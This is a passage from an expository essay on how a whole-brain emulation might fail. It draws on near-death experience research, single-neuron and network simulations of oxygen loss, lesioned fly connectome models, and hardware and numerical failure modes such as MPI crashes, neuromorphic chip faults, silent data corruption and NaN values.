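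The result gives little support to the second explanation. The survey asked about auras and near-death experiences at any time in a person's life, so it can't show that a wave occurred during any particular near-death experience. Its organisers advertised it as a survey of near-death experiences and headache, which may have attracted people who had had both. About 24% of participants qualified as having had an aura, compared with about 4% in studies of the general population. A later study that Martial and colleagues cite found that near-death experiences in migraine patients were linked to REM sleep intruding into waking life, whether or not the patients had auras.

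### Who can report, and what they are remembering

Most people whose hearts stop do not survive to describe it. Let $s$ be the share of patients who give an interview, $r$ the share of those who report a near-death experience, and $q$ the unknown share of everyone else who had one. The true share is then

$$p = s\,r + (1-s)\,q.$$

In AWARE, $s$ was 140 out of 2,060, or about 0.068, and $r$ was 0.09, so $p$ was about $0.006 + 0.932\,q$, which could be anything from under 1% to about 94%. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the interviews about how often dying people have such experiences, unless those who died were similar to those who lived. The two groups may well have differed, since survivors have often had shorter arrests or healthier brains.

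Even $r$ may be too low, because people can forget. One student in Lempert and colleagues' study stayed on his feet but stared ahead and could not count for ten seconds, and he remembered none of it. Others raised their heads or sat up during a faint and did not remember doing so. They may have felt nothing, or felt something and forgotten it. Resuscitation may also affect what people remember, because doctors often give adrenaline, which Martial and colleagues think could strengthen memories.

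People can also remember things that didn't happen. Martial's group found that coma survivors who reported near-death experiences were worse than other survivors at telling where a memory had come from, and more prone to false recollections. This makes the details and timing of their reports less reliable, though it doesn't mean they made their experiences up.

Ross and colleagues suggest that forgotten awareness could help explain why 20 to 50% of cardiac arrest survivors develop post-traumatic stress disorder. That is possible, but nearly dying and then waking up in intensive care could easily cause the disorder without it.

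The timing matters most for emulations. A near-death experience could happen as the brain shuts down, while it is nearly silent, or as it recovers. The migraine survey's organisers argue that even the nearly silent period can't be ruled out, because nerve endings go on releasing tiny, uncoordinated packets of transmitter when the EEG is flat. But cortical neurons recorded in suffocated rats stop firing during that period, and it is hard to see how neurons in that state could support anything as organised as a conversation or a walk towards a light.

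These experiences are much more likely to happen during recovery. A third of the students who hallucinated while fainting said that the hallucinations were still fading as they came round. Researchers who studied pilots after blackouts also placed the pilots' dreams just before they became fully oriented. Martial and colleagues cite recordings from inside rat neurons as a further reason to look at the slow recovery after resuscitation. A dream from that period would feel to the survivor like a memory of dying, because they wouldn't notice the gap between the two.

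If near-death experiences mostly come from recovery, we can learn little from them about a permanent halt or a clean pause, because neither involves a gradual recovery. They would be more relevant to an emulation that an operator repaired while it was still running, by reconnecting its missing parts one at a time. Such an emulation could be confused for a long time while recovering, even if its breakdown had been too quick for it to notice.

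## Simulations of dying neurons and damaged networks

In a simulation, a researcher can cut off the energy supply or delete connections and record every neuron's voltage throughout, whereas survivors cannot report what their neurons were doing during an experience. Most of these simulations are far simpler than a brain emulation would be, but they show what a model must contain before it can fail as a dying brain does, and what happens to a network that only loses some of its connections.

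### How one neuron runs down

Zandt, ten Haken and colleagues (2011), in *Neural Dynamics during Anoxia and the "Wave of Death"*, set out to explain the terminal wave in van Rijn and colleagues' decapitated rats with a model of a single neuron. Its voltage $V$ changes as ions flow through the membrane:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt}=-(I_{Na}+I_K+I_{Cl}),\qquad I_x=g_x\,(V-E_x).$$

$C$ is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, and $I_x$ is the current that ion $x$ carries. The conductance $g_x$ rises as more of that ion's channels open. $E_x$ is the voltage at which the ion stops flowing. The earlier formula for potassium is one case of the Nernst equation, which covers any ion:

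$$E_x=\frac{k_BT}{z_xe}\ln\frac{[x]_{\text{out}}}{[x]_{\text{in}}}.$$

Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, $T$ the absolute temperature and $z_xe$ the charge of the ion. With the healthy neuron's concentrations, this gives about −96 millivolts for potassium, +53 for sodium and −82 for chloride. At rest, the ions mostly leak through channels that are always open. The voltage settles at the average of the three values, weighted by how easily each ion leaks:

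$$V_{\text{rest}}\approx\frac{0.05\,(-96)+0.05\,(-82)+0.0175\,(53)}{0.05+0.05+0.0175}\approx-68\ \text{mV}.$$

The pumps do not appear in this formula, but they keep the concentrations steady. They return some of the potassium that leaks out, and glial cells (the brain's support cells) and the blood carry away the rest. To simulate a complete loss of oxygen and glucose, Zandt and colleagues set all three processes to zero at once.

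Potassium then collected outside the neuron. The space outside has only half the volume of the cell, so the concentration there doubles when the neuron loses just 1.4% of its potassium. That raises $E_K$ to about −77 millivolts and the resting voltage to about −60, close to the firing threshold of around −58.

The simulated neuron reached the threshold after 28.7 seconds. Zandt and colleagues report that its voltage drifted by about 0.7 millivolts a second, although a rise from −68 to −58 millivolts in that time averages only half as much. The neuron then began to fire without any input, ten times a second at first. Each spike released more potassium, which raised the voltage and brought on the next spike sooner. Within seven seconds it was firing 500 times a second. In the last two of those seconds, the average voltage rose from −50 to −20 millivolts and the spikes shrank to nothing as the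 neuron entered depolarization block.

Zandt and colleagues then added up the signals of many such neurons, slightly out of step with one another, and applied the same filter as in the rat recordings. This produced a slow wave much like the one in the rats. *Linking a genetic defect in migraine to spreading depression* (2014), by another group, reproduced the simulation, and Charpier reports that the simulation agrees with recordings from inside dying neurons. Zandt and colleagues also argued that a blocked neuron is not dead, since new fuel could restart its pumps, and later resuscitation experiments in rats confirmed this.

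If a simulation holds the ion concentrations constant, the effect disappears. $E_K$ and the other two values do not change, so the voltage stays at −68 millivolts however long the pumps are off.

*An electrodiffusive, ion conserving Pinsky-Rinzel model with homeostatic mechanisms* (Sætra, Einevoll and Halnes, 2020) compares two models of a neuron in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The first is an existing model that treats ion concentrations as constant, and the second is a new version that tracks sodium, potassium, calcium and chloride inside and outside the cell. When the researchers turned off the mechanisms that need ATP, the new version's voltage rose slowly for about 48 seconds, then the neuron fired a burst and went into depolarization block.

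With the pumps working, a weak input made both versions fire about once a second for an hour of simulated time. A stronger input made them fire about three times a second. The version with constant concentrations could continue indefinitely, but the other sped up after about five seconds and fell into block about ten seconds after the input began, because its pumps could not keep up. Sætra and colleagues accept that three spikes a second is a low limit, and they expect that adding glia would raise it.

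The comparison implies that an emulation could behave normally for a long time without simulating how neurons run down, so its builders might have little reason to include that process. Runaway firing in a brain eventually uses up the ion gradients that make it possible, but in an emulation with constant ion concentrations, it could continue until somebody stopped the program.

### A network short of oxygen

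Shared rhythms and seizures arise only in networks of neurons. In *Mechanisms underlying pathological cortical bursts during metabolic depletion*, Dutta, Iyer and colleagues (2023) simulated a network of 400 neurons, 320 excitatory and 80 inhibitory, whose ion pumps draw on a limited supply of oxygen. With plenty of oxygen, the neurons kept each other firing irregularly without outside input, much as cortical neurons do in an awake animal.

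The effect of reducing the oxygen depended on how much potassium surrounded the cells. At low potassium the network fell silent. At moderately raised levels it had seizures, in which nearly every neuron took part and used up the local oxygen, followed by a pause while the oxygen built up again. At very high levels it produced irregular bursts separated by silence. Dutta and colleagues found that this last pattern was a good match for the EEGs of 17 babies recovering from a lack of oxygen at birth.

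In the seizure and burst states, the network alternated between activity and pauses while the supply stayed low, rather than falling permanently silent. An operator who knew only that an emulation was short of simulated oxygen could not predict which of these patterns it would show.

Restoring the oxygen supply did not always help. At normal potassium levels, the network recovered from one second of severe oxygen loss, but when the loss lasted two seconds, it collapsed after the oxygen had returned. As the pumps cleared sodium from the cells, they drew in two potassium ions for every three sodium ions they pushed out. This removed so much potassium from the fluid outside that the neurons' resting voltage fell too low for the network to sustain its activity.

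Silence was not necessarily permanent either. At normal oxygen and potassium levels, the network could be active or silent, and a weak random input was enough to start a silent network. Ordinary synaptic currents in the active network were up to a hundred times stronger than this input. If a stray signal can restart an emulation, its operator should not treat silence as proof that the run is over.

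Dutta and colleagues also saw brief synchronised activity as the network fell silent and again as it recovered, which they compare to the terminal wave and the wave of resuscitation. But their network differs from a dying cortex, where synapses fail before the terminal wave. Zandt and colleagues relied on this early failure when they modelled a single neuron without input from others. In Dutta and colleagues' network, oxygen affects activity only through the pumps, so nothing makes the synapses fail first.

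A partly realistic emulation could make the same simplification. If its builders added ion pumps and an energy supply but left the synapses as simple switches, every neuron's final burst would reach its neighbours. The emulation would then lack the silence that probably keeps dying people from feeling the wave. An emulation with only some of this biology might therefore have a worse ending than one with all or none of it.

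### Which phases could occur in today's simulations

Other models add more detail, such as the fluid between cells, which a model must include for the wave to travel. *Multiscale Computer Modeling of Spreading Depolarization in Brain Slices* describes a simulated slice of 36,000 neurons, with ions and oxygen diffusing between them. The wave crossed the slice at 2 to 4 millimetres a minute, a realistic speed. *The Role of Cell Volume in the Dynamics of Seizure* describes a model neuron in which water follows the ions. The neuron swelled when the oxygen fell to zero. Hübel, Hosseini-Zare and colleagues (2017), in *The role of glutamate in neuronal ion homeostasis*, added the build-up and removal of glutamate.

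The table combines these results with the biology from the animal experiments.

| What happens in a dying brain | What a model needs to reproduce it | Fly models | Mouse cortex simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fast rhythms | Synapses that release more transmitter as oxygen falls | No | Probably not |
| Slow rhythms | Potassium channels that open when ATP runs low | No | Probably not |
| Silence before the wave | Synapses that fail without energy | No | Probably not |
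| A neuron's last burst and block | Channels that produce spikes, ion pumps, changing concentrations | No | Channels at most |
| Spread of the wave | All of the above row, plus diffusion between cells | No | Probably not |
| Swelling | Cell volume that changes with the ions | No | Probably not |
| Wave of resuscitation | Pumps that restart when fuel returns | No | Probably not |
| Disinhibition | Inhibitory connections and some ongoing activity | Yes | Probably |

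The entries in the fly column follow from the models' equations. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) lists what its fly model leaves out, including electrical synapses, neuromodulation and spontaneous activity. The mouse column is partly an inference. The simulated mouse neurons are much more detailed than the fly neurons, but Sætra and colleagues point out that most neuron models, including those in large networks, treat ion concentrations as constant.

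So neither kind of simulation is likely to go through anything like oxygen loss, whatever happens to the computer. But both can lose connections, which is all the last row of the table requires.

### A creature with five connections

*Death of a Gedanken Creature* (Thaler, 1995) describes a thought experiment (*Gedankenexperiment* in German) about an animal whose nervous system is small enough to work through by hand. The animal has two sensory cells, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either on (1) or off (0). The cells match when it meets food ({0,0} or {1,1}) and differ when it meets a predator.

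Both sensory cells excite a hidden neuron $h$ and an output neuron $y$. The hidden neuron inhibits the output neuron with a strength of 2. Each neuron produces a 1 if its total input exceeds its threshold, and otherwise a 0:

$$h=1\ \text{if}\ x_1+x_2>1.5,\qquad y=1\ \text{if}\ x_1+x_2-2h>0.5.$$

The creature flees if $y$ is 1 and approaches if $y$ is 0. When it encounters the food {1,1}, its hidden neuron fires, the output neuron receives $1+1-2=0$, and the creature approaches. If the inhibitory link breaks, the output neuron receives 2 instead, and the creature flees from the food.

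There are five connections to cut and four things the creature can meet, which makes 20 cases.

| Cut connection | Food {0,0} | Food {1,1} | Predator {1,0} | Predator {0,1} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ to $h$ | approaches | false alarm | flees | flees |
| $x_2$ to $h$ | approaches | false alarm | flees | flees |
| $h$ to $y$ | approaches | false alarm | flees | flees |
| $x_1$ to $y$ | approaches | approaches | missed | flees |
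| $x_2$ to $y$ | approaches | approaches | flees | missed |

The creature reacts correctly in 15 cases, raises three false alarms and misses two predators. All three false alarms result from disinhibition, but only one comes from cutting an inhibitory connection. In the other two, the lost connection excited the inhibitory neuron. So knowing whether a missing connection was excitatory or inhibitory isn't enough to tell whether its loss will raise or lower activity.

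False alarms become more common and then less common as more connections are cut. Across all possible combinations of cuts, the creature flees from {1,1} in 60% of cases with one cut, 90% with two, 70% with three, 40% with four and none with five. The rate of missed predators rises steadily, from 20% with one cut to 100% with five. Light damage mostly removes the brake on fleeing, while heavy damage also removes the signal to flee. So even a network with no energy supply to lose can go through a period of excess activity before going silent, although five connections are too few to show how common this would be in a brain.

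### Ten thousand simulated deaths

Thaler also built a more advanced creature with six processing neurons and 15 connections, and trained it to make the same distinction. He set both sensory inputs to one half, so that they indicated neither food nor a predator, and simulated 10,000 deaths by cutting connections at random. The output was often near 0 or 1, as if the creature had met food or a predator. It also clustered near 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73.

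Thaler calls such outputs hallucinations. An output of 0.27 might mean food with some danger, 0.73 a slow predator that a brave creature could eat, and 0.50 either nothing or an equal mixture of food and predator. Thaler grants that these are human interpretations, and that the creature would need further networks to attach any meaning to the numbers.

There may be a duller explanation for the clusters. Networks trained in this way commonly convert a neuron's total input $z$ into an output of

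$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function gives exactly 0.50 for an input of 0, 0.27 for −1 and 0.73 for +1. If Thaler's network used this function, the cluster at 0.50 could consist largely of output neurons that were receiving no input, and the strange new animal would then be the default output of disconnected neurons.

The simple creature has a similar problem. When it has lost all its connections, it outputs 0, which Thaler counts as a hallucination of food. But a neuron with no input also outputs 0. If Thaler had chosen 0 to mean "flee", the same dead network would have counted as hallucinating a predator. Nothing inside the creature would have changed, so we cannot infer from an output's label whether the creature feels anything, let alone fear.

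The creature also has no activity that continues between calculations. The program calculates one output for each pattern of cuts, and only the damage carries over to the next calculation. The succession of images that Thaler describes comes from repeating the calculation after each cut. The model includes approach and retreat, but no pleasure or pain.

Thaler (1996) nevertheless extended the idea to people in *The Death Dream and Near-Death Darwinism*, arguing that as a dying brain loses its connections, its memories return in a "death dream" that may seem to last forever. In this account, people who expect kindness from others find themselves in paradise, and people who see greed in themselves end up in a nightmare. The simulations could not test these claims. Thaler had even written in the 1995 paper that victims of catastrophic brain injury have "no dread of agony at this level of neural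 damage."

Gunn (1998), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Have a Near-Death Experience?*, objected from the standpoint of literary criticism. Gunn argued that the world of Thaler's creature is a closed text of zeros and ones that refers only to itself, and that the creature has no unconscious or sense of self. On this view, its simulated death can represent a human death but isn't an experience of one. Some of Gunn's supporting arguments are outdated, such as the claim that no computer could recognise a face, but the main objection doesn't depend on them. Even a perfectly detailed description of pain is only a description, so Thaler needed some reason to think that the network was more than a description.

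In *The Emerging Intelligence and Its Critical Look at Us*, Thaler (1998) replies that Gunn's view of AI is outdated and that Gunn ignored an explicit warning that the creature was oversimplified. He also argues that the effect will occur in any network whose units add up signals from other units, whether silicon or flesh. Because he holds that feelings are just patterns of activity, he concludes that a network trained to turn its own internal noise into a sense of self would be conscious, and that anyone who doubted this could "just ask it."

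Thaler is probably right that the effect is general, but this makes it weaker evidence of experience. A damaged network that reads postcodes will also mistake one familiar thing for another, and few people would say that it is dreaming. Asking the network would not help much, because a network trained to report a sense of self will do so whether or not it has one. Thaler's argument supports only a claim about behavior, that a damaged network may respond to things that are not there. That could matter in an emulation that can feel, since a false alarm might frighten it as much as a real one.

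### Damage in whole fly brains

Researchers can now damage a simulated fly brain as Thaler damaged a handful of simulated neurons. Minnick and colleagues put a network of 172,433 neurons, covering the brain and nerve cord, into a simulated body and let it look for three sources of odour behind a wall. The intact fly found all three every time. When the researchers removed 20% of the neurons at random, it found 2.5 on average. With 30% removed it found 1.3, and with half removed it found 0.3.

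Removing the 1% of neurons with the most synapses was far worse. The fly found none of the sources, its leg neurons almost stopped firing, and its body fell over in 11 of 20 runs. The same amount of damage can therefore have little effect or a severe one, depending on which neurons are lost. When only the mushroom body, a centre for learning about odours, was damaged, the fly walked normally but again found no sources. When Minnick and colleagues removed the same number of neurons at random, it found 2.55 on average.

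The fly model can also lose inhibition. In one test, sugar on the fly's taste neurons made a motor neuron that extends the proboscis fire at 1.9 spikes a second, and adding a bitter taste cut the rate to 0.76. When the researchers randomly rewired the outgoing connections of the bitter-sensing neurons, the bitter signal was still present but no longer suppressed the response, and the rate rose to 1.93.

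However, inhibition has an effect only if there is activity to inhibit. The fly network is silent until it is stimulated, and Minnick and colleagues found that stimulating regions with mostly inhibitory output changed nothing elsewhere. Removing inhibitory connections from a silent network would presumably change nothing either. A more complete emulation, with the constant background activity of a real brain, should be more prone to disinhibition than the fly models.

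A neuron can also lose inhibition while all its connections remain in place. Inhibitory signals often work by letting chloride into the cell, and they weaken if the cell can't remove it. In *Role of chloride concentration in modulating seizure transitions* (2026), a simulated network with badly impaired chloride control had seizures that barely responded to stronger inhibition. Seizure simulations are no longer limited to small networks. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a model on the scale of the human brain that its builders ran in both a normal and an epileptic condition. The model is based on brain scans but does not emulate any particular person.

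In the fly model, the closest thing to Thaler's frightened creature came from a learning experiment. Minnick and colleagues weakened the synapses between the mushroom body's main cells and some of its output neurons while the fly was foraging. Firing in the neurons that drive approach fell from 103 to 37 spikes per simulation step, while firing in those that drive avoidance barely changed. All 20 flies reached the odour before the weakening and turned away from it afterwards.

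The researchers call the balance between the two groups the fly's "valence", psychologists' word for how good or bad something feels. In the model, valence is a number in the rule that steers the body. When they changed the rule to use the groups' total activity instead of the balance, all 20 flies still reached the odour despite the same weakening. As with Thaler's zeros and ones, whether the damage looks like aversion depends partly on how someone chose to interpret the output.

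The model had some faults from the start. In the version built straight from the wiring data, about two-thirds of the mushroom body's main cells kept firing after an odour activated them, even when the researchers removed all input from the smell receptors. The cause was a loop of excitatory connections that seem to be much weaker in a real fly, or partly electrical. Reducing one class of synapse to 15% of its strength largely fixed the problem. Another fly model, in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026), fully reproduced only 8 of 13 benchmark results, so an intact model is an imperfect baseline for judging a damaged one.

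### What an observer would notice

Gao (2026), in *From Connection Loss to Collision*, tested whether damage to a fly model can be detected before it does harm. The model had 138,639 neurons and had to escape from a pursuer in a simple simulated world. Eight of the neurons triggered and steered the escape. The intact model always escaped. After Gao deleted half of the model's connections at random, the pursuer caught it within a second in 11 of 48 runs.

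That result came from a steering rule that turned the fly in proportion to the neural signal. With a rule that always turned it as sharply as possible, the fly escaped all 48 times, even though the neurons triggered the escape at the same moments under both rules. On average, the damage delayed the escape by 80 milliseconds.

Gao then looked for early warnings in the first 400 milliseconds. An alarm for unusually low firing in the eight neurons detected only 2 of the 13 collisions across all levels of damage, and went off in 51 of 275 runs that ended well. An alarm for total activity above twice the normal level detected none of the collisions.

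Total activity was also misleading. Over the first 400 milliseconds, networks that had lost half of their connections fired slightly less than intact ones. Over the full second, they fired 14 to 50% more, depending on how Gao had arranged the visual input. The increase could reflect disinhibition, or the approaching pursuer may have stimulated the damaged flies for longer because they started to escape later. Gao's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

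The eight output neurons could also be silent while the rest of the network was active. This happened after the fly's burst of speed in 474 of 543 runs, in both intact and damaged networks. Someone who monitored an emulation only through its behavior, or through the neurons that control that behavior, could easily and wrongly conclude that a run had ended.

In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) studied a circuit of 148 neurons that makes a simulated fly walk. Removing any one of three particular neurons destroyed its ability to walk. Removing one neuron produced a loss of 0.912 on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1, but adding a neuron from outside the circuit reduced the loss to 0.078, so even a part that appears essential may have a substitute.

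Mahdavi and colleagues stress that holding a neuron at a fixed value, blocking its output and deleting it from the model are different interventions with different consequences. In their tests, a removed neuron stays at zero and sends no output. A neuron frozen at a high value could keep exciting its neighbours for as long as the program ran. Which of these happens when part of an emulation fails depends on the computer and on how its software handles the failure.

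## How large simulations fail on real computers

When part of a computer breaks, the effect on an emulation depends mostly on whether the rest keeps calculating. A failure that stops everything is close to a clean halt, but if some of the machine continues, the emulation runs in a degraded state, and any distress would have to occur during that run.

Today's fly models are unlikely to fail only in part. Zanichelli and colleagues note that one graphics processor (GPU) can simulate a whole insect-scale nervous system, and if that GPU fails, the whole model normally stops. Simulating a mammal's brain takes many processors. Fugaku, the supercomputer on which the Allen Institute and its partners ran their mouse cortex simulation, has 158,976 nodes, each in effect a separate computer.

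### How often something breaks

A large machine fails more often than a small one because it has more parts. If a single part fails once every $\mu_{\text{ind}}$ on average, then, as *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) explains, a machine with $N$ such parts has a failure every

$$\mu=\frac{\mu_{\text{ind}}}{N}.$$

The best recent figures come from companies that train large AI models. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. That is about one every three hours, or one per GPU every 5.8 years. At the same rate, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 30 minutes, which matches an estimate in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). A projection from Meta's other clusters is one failure every 14 minutes for 131,072 GPUs, compared with one every 23 minutes at the Llama 3 rate.

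If Fugaku's nodes failed as often as Meta's GPUs, one would fail every 19 minutes. In that time the mouse cortex simulation might cover only 36 seconds of brain time. Fugaku uses different processors, which may well be more reliable, but a long run on a machine of that size would have to tolerate failures.

### When one machine dies and the rest wait

Large brain simulations run as many processes, each a copy of the program with its own share of the neurons. *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks* (Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel, 2026) describes how these processes work together in NEST, a widely used simulator. In every cycle, a process delivers incoming spikes to its neurons, updates the neurons, collects the new spikes and exchanges them with the other processes. No process can start the next cycle until the exchange is complete. Most of the time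 that appears to go on communication is spent waiting for the slowest machine.

If one machine fails, the others finish their cycle and wait for spikes that never arrive, which pauses the emulation. The cycle is short because, as NEST's *Scheduling and simulation flow* explains, processes can work separately only for as long as the fastest signal takes to travel between two neurons. In Lober and colleagues' example, that is 0.1 milliseconds, much shorter than a spike in a living neuron.

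When one process crashes, whether the others wait or shut down depends mostly on the Message Passing Interface (MPI), the standard that such programs use to exchange data. According to MPI Forum's *3.8. Error Handling*, the standard has no mechanism for handling a crashed process. If the software does detect an error, by default it aborts every connected process, as MPI Forum's *10.3. Error Handling* describes, although a programmer can change this. Whether the other processes wait or abort, the emulation does not keep running with a piece missing.

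Open MPI's *5.3. User-Level Fault Mitigation (ULFM)* describes an extension that lets a program continue when part of it fails. After a failure, every exchange must either succeed or report an error instead of blocking indefinitely. A simulator that used this to carry on without the failed machine's neurons would run in a degraded state instead of halting. More resilient software could therefore be worse for an emulation, unless it restored the missing neurons before continuing.

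How bad such a run would be depends partly on how the program distributed neurons across machines. Simulators usually assign neurons to machines in turn, so one failed machine would remove a small share of the neurons from every brain area. Lober and colleagues propose a faster scheme that assigns whole areas to processes and exchanges spikes between areas only every millisecond. If a machine failed under that scheme and the rest kept running, the emulation would lose an entire area, which would resemble a stroke more than scattered cell death. In the simulated fly, losing a few well-connected neurons did far more damage than losing many random ones, so the difference between the two schemes could be large.

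### Hardware that carries on

Some computers are designed to keep running after a failure. SpiNNaker, developed at the University of Manchester for spiking networks, has up to a million small processor cores. Rowley, Brenninkmeijer and colleagues (2018) say in *SpiNNTools* that it is normal for some chips to have 17 working cores instead of 18. Each board stores a list of its known faults, and the software places no neurons on the faulty parts. An emulation would lose nothing to these faults, because the operator knows about them before the run begins.

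Lost messages are a bigger problem. SpiNNaker's chips send each other spikes as small packets, and if traffic jams, the router drops a packet after a set time to keep the machine from locking up. Extra software can catch the dropped packet and send it again later, but the hardware can hold only one. If the router drops a second packet while the first is still there, the second is lost, and the software just adds it to a count that the user sees after the run. Jams are presumably most likely when many neurons fire together, so an emulation would tend to lose spikes when it was most active, as in a seizure.

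A core can also fail during a run. Rowley and colleagues' tools treat a timed run as failed if any core has not reached its finishing state when the time is up, and then signal the cores that are still running to stop. Those cores may therefore have been computing without the failed core's neurons for much of the run.

Such losses can occur without showing in a network's output. *Intrinsic Numerical Robustness and Fault Tolerance in a Neuromorphic Algorithm* (2026) describes a spiking network that solves equations from physics and engineering. Its accuracy stayed the same as it lost neurons, until the losses passed a threshold and accuracy broke down. The threshold was higher when more neurons shared each part of the problem. Randomly dropping spikes had a similar effect. Nobody knows whether an emulation's experience would withstand such losses as well as this network's accuracy did.

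*Migrate Computation, Not Data* (2026) compares ways of handling failed cores on a simulated 1,024-core version of Intel's Loihi chip, with up to half the cores failing. The software can move the affected neurons to healthy cores, keep 6.25% of cores in reserve, store duplicate neurons in advance, or switch off the faulty cores and continue. Moving neurons seems best for an emulation, but it requires free space, and real networks often fill more than 90% of a chip. If a network fills 90% of the chip, the healthy cores are full once 10% of all cores have failed.

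### Analogue chips when the power goes

BrainScaleS represents a neuron's voltage as a real voltage in a physical circuit, whereas SpiNNaker uses a program to calculate it as a number. *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) describes a silicon wafer 20 centimetres across, with up to about 200,000 of these physical neurons, that works in continuous time without solving equations. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) explains that the neurons' speed comes from the transistors and capacitors themselves. The neurons run about 10,000 times faster than biological ones, so a second of brain activity takes a tenth of a millisecond.

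A power cut on such a chip has no last time step. The circuits pass through whatever voltages physics dictates, and their design allows a rough estimate of how long this might take. A neuron whose voltage returns to rest with a time constant of 20 milliseconds in a brain would do so on the chip with

$$\tau=\frac{20\ \text{ms}}{10{,}000}=2\ \mu\text{s}.$$

If the resting voltage stayed fixed, less than 1% of any disturbance would remain after 10 microseconds.

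The BrainScaleS chip must hold its neurons' resting voltages and firing thresholds electrically, in what *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020) calls a capacitive memory. These settings would drift during a power failure, because power supplies rarely drop to zero at once. If the supply took one millisecond to fade, the circuits would go through the equivalent of ten seconds of brain time as the settings drifted. Neurons might fire uncontrollably if the thresholds fell first, and would go quiet if the resting voltages did.

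Ten seconds is more than half the 17 seconds that a decapitated rat's EEG takes to go flat. So on fast analogue hardware, an emulation may keep running briefly in a degraded state after the power is cut, even though the stop looks instantaneous to the operator. This is an inference from the design, and recording the circuits during a power cut could test it.

Like SpiNNaker, BrainScaleS can keep running with broken parts. *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023) describes a design that works despite component failures and variation between circuits.

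### Errors that nobody notices

Computers detect many of their own faults. In a classification from ByteDance's clusters that *From Detection to Recovery* reproduces, errors in GPU memory make up 38.9% of failures. But sometimes a processor produces a wrong result with no warning from the hardware, which engineers call silent data corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 training run to it. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) counts six such interruptions in 54 days, and cites Google's estimate of one silent corruption event every week or two while training Gemini.

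These figures include only corruption that somebody noticed. *TrainSDC* (2026) tests a purpose-built detector by injecting faults into two small language models during training. The detector caught 71% of the faults in one model and 63% in the other, but only 43% and 41% of the faults that changed just ten numbers. Silent corruption is therefore probably much more common than the published counts indicate.

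The effect of a wrong number on an emulation depends on where the error occurs. In the fly model described earlier, a neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45. If a fault flips the bit that stores the sign, the voltage becomes +52. The neuron fires once and resets to −52, which removes the error, but the false spike still reaches other neurons. An error too small to cause a spike mostly decays within a tenth of a second.

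An error in a connection strength is more serious, because the fly model never recalculates its table of connections. An inhibitory connection with the wrong sign would excite its target for the rest of the run, and any checkpoint saved after the error would contain it too.

A single flipped bit can also turn an ordinary number into a special value. In the usual format for decimals, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 1.0 into infinity and 1.5 into "not a number", or NaN. Computers normally use NaN for calculations with no meaningful answer, such as infinity minus infinity.

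### When the numbers blow up

An emulation can also produce such values on perfectly healthy hardware, if its time step is too long. Take a leaky neuron whose voltage drifts back to rest with time constant $\tau$. The simplest method, called forward Euler, works out how fast the voltage is changing now and assumes that this rate will hold for the whole step $h$. If $e_n$ is the distance from rest after step $n$, then

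$$e_{n+1}=e_n-\frac{h}{\tau}\,e_n=\left(1-\frac{h}{\tau}\right)e_n.$$

With $h=2.5\,\tau$, each step multiplies the neuron's distance from rest by −1.5. A neuron that starts 1 millivolt above rest should return smoothly, but its simulated distance from rest goes 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.4, 5.1, −7.6, 11.4 millivolts. The swings grow whenever $h$ is more than twice $\tau$.

A neuron like those in the fly model fires at 7 millivolts above rest, so the sixth step causes a false spike. Firing then resets the voltage to rest and ends the swings until the next disturbance. These resets would keep the voltage from growing to infinity, but the error would make the neuron hypersensitive, because even a tiny input would eventually make it fire.

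A model neuron without a reset has no such limit. After about 1,750 steps, its voltage exceeds the largest number that standard double precision can store and becomes infinite. The next calculation subtracts infinity from infinity, and the voltage becomes NaN ("not a number").

In practice, no one would use a 50-millisecond step for a neuron with a 20-millisecond time constant. NEST's default step is 0.1 milliseconds, which multiplies the distance by 0.995 and keeps the simulation stable. But detailed neurons contain faster processes, and for a process with a time constant of 0.04 milliseconds, the default step is again 2.5 times the time constant and would be unstable with the same method. Builders can avoid this with an implicit method, which calculates the change from the voltage at the end of the step. The factor is then $1/(1+h/\tau)$, or about 0.29 in this example, and the error shrinks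 at any step size.

Mistakes still happen, and the software may keep running when they do. Brian's *Known issues*, part of the manual for another popular simulator, says that an unsuitable method typically produces NaN values or large oscillations, and that Brian then issues a warning but no error. In *Integration error with arbitrary input*, a thread on Brian's forum, a user describes a simulation that ran to the end even though its results were mostly NaNs.

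### What a neuron does when its voltage is not a number

Every ordinary comparison with NaN is false. For example, NaN is neither greater nor less than −45. So a neuron that fires when its voltage exceeds a threshold will not fire if the voltage is NaN.

The code of two simulators confirms this. In NEURON, which simulates detailed neurons, *netcvode.cpp* sends a spike only if the voltage is greater than the threshold. A neuron whose voltage is NaN fails this test at every step, so it sends no spikes, and the test reports no error.

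NEST's *aeif_cond_exp.cpp*, which defines one of NEST's neuron types, does contain a check for unreasonable values, but NaN slips through it. For a neuron that is not in the brief rest period after a spike, three bad voltages have three different results:

| Corrupted voltage | Check for unreasonable values | Firing test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5,000 millivolts | passes | fires | one false spike, then a reset |
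| −5,000 millivolts | fails | not reached | the whole simulation stops with an error |
| NaN | passes | does not fire | the neuron falls silent and the run continues |

These results come from reading the code, not from a test run, and they depend on small programming choices. If the rule were "fire unless the voltage is below threshold", which is equivalent for ordinary numbers, a neuron at NaN would fire.

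In a purely spiking network, a neuron silenced by a NaN doesn't spread the NaN to other neurons, because it sends no spikes. The rest of the network loses that neuron's signals, much as if its outgoing connections had been cut, and may become overactive if the neuron was inhibitory.

Neurons that influence each other continuously pass the fault on. Some living neurons have electrical synapses, through which a current flows in proportion to the difference between the two cells' voltages:

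$$I_{ij}=g\,(v_j-v_i).$$

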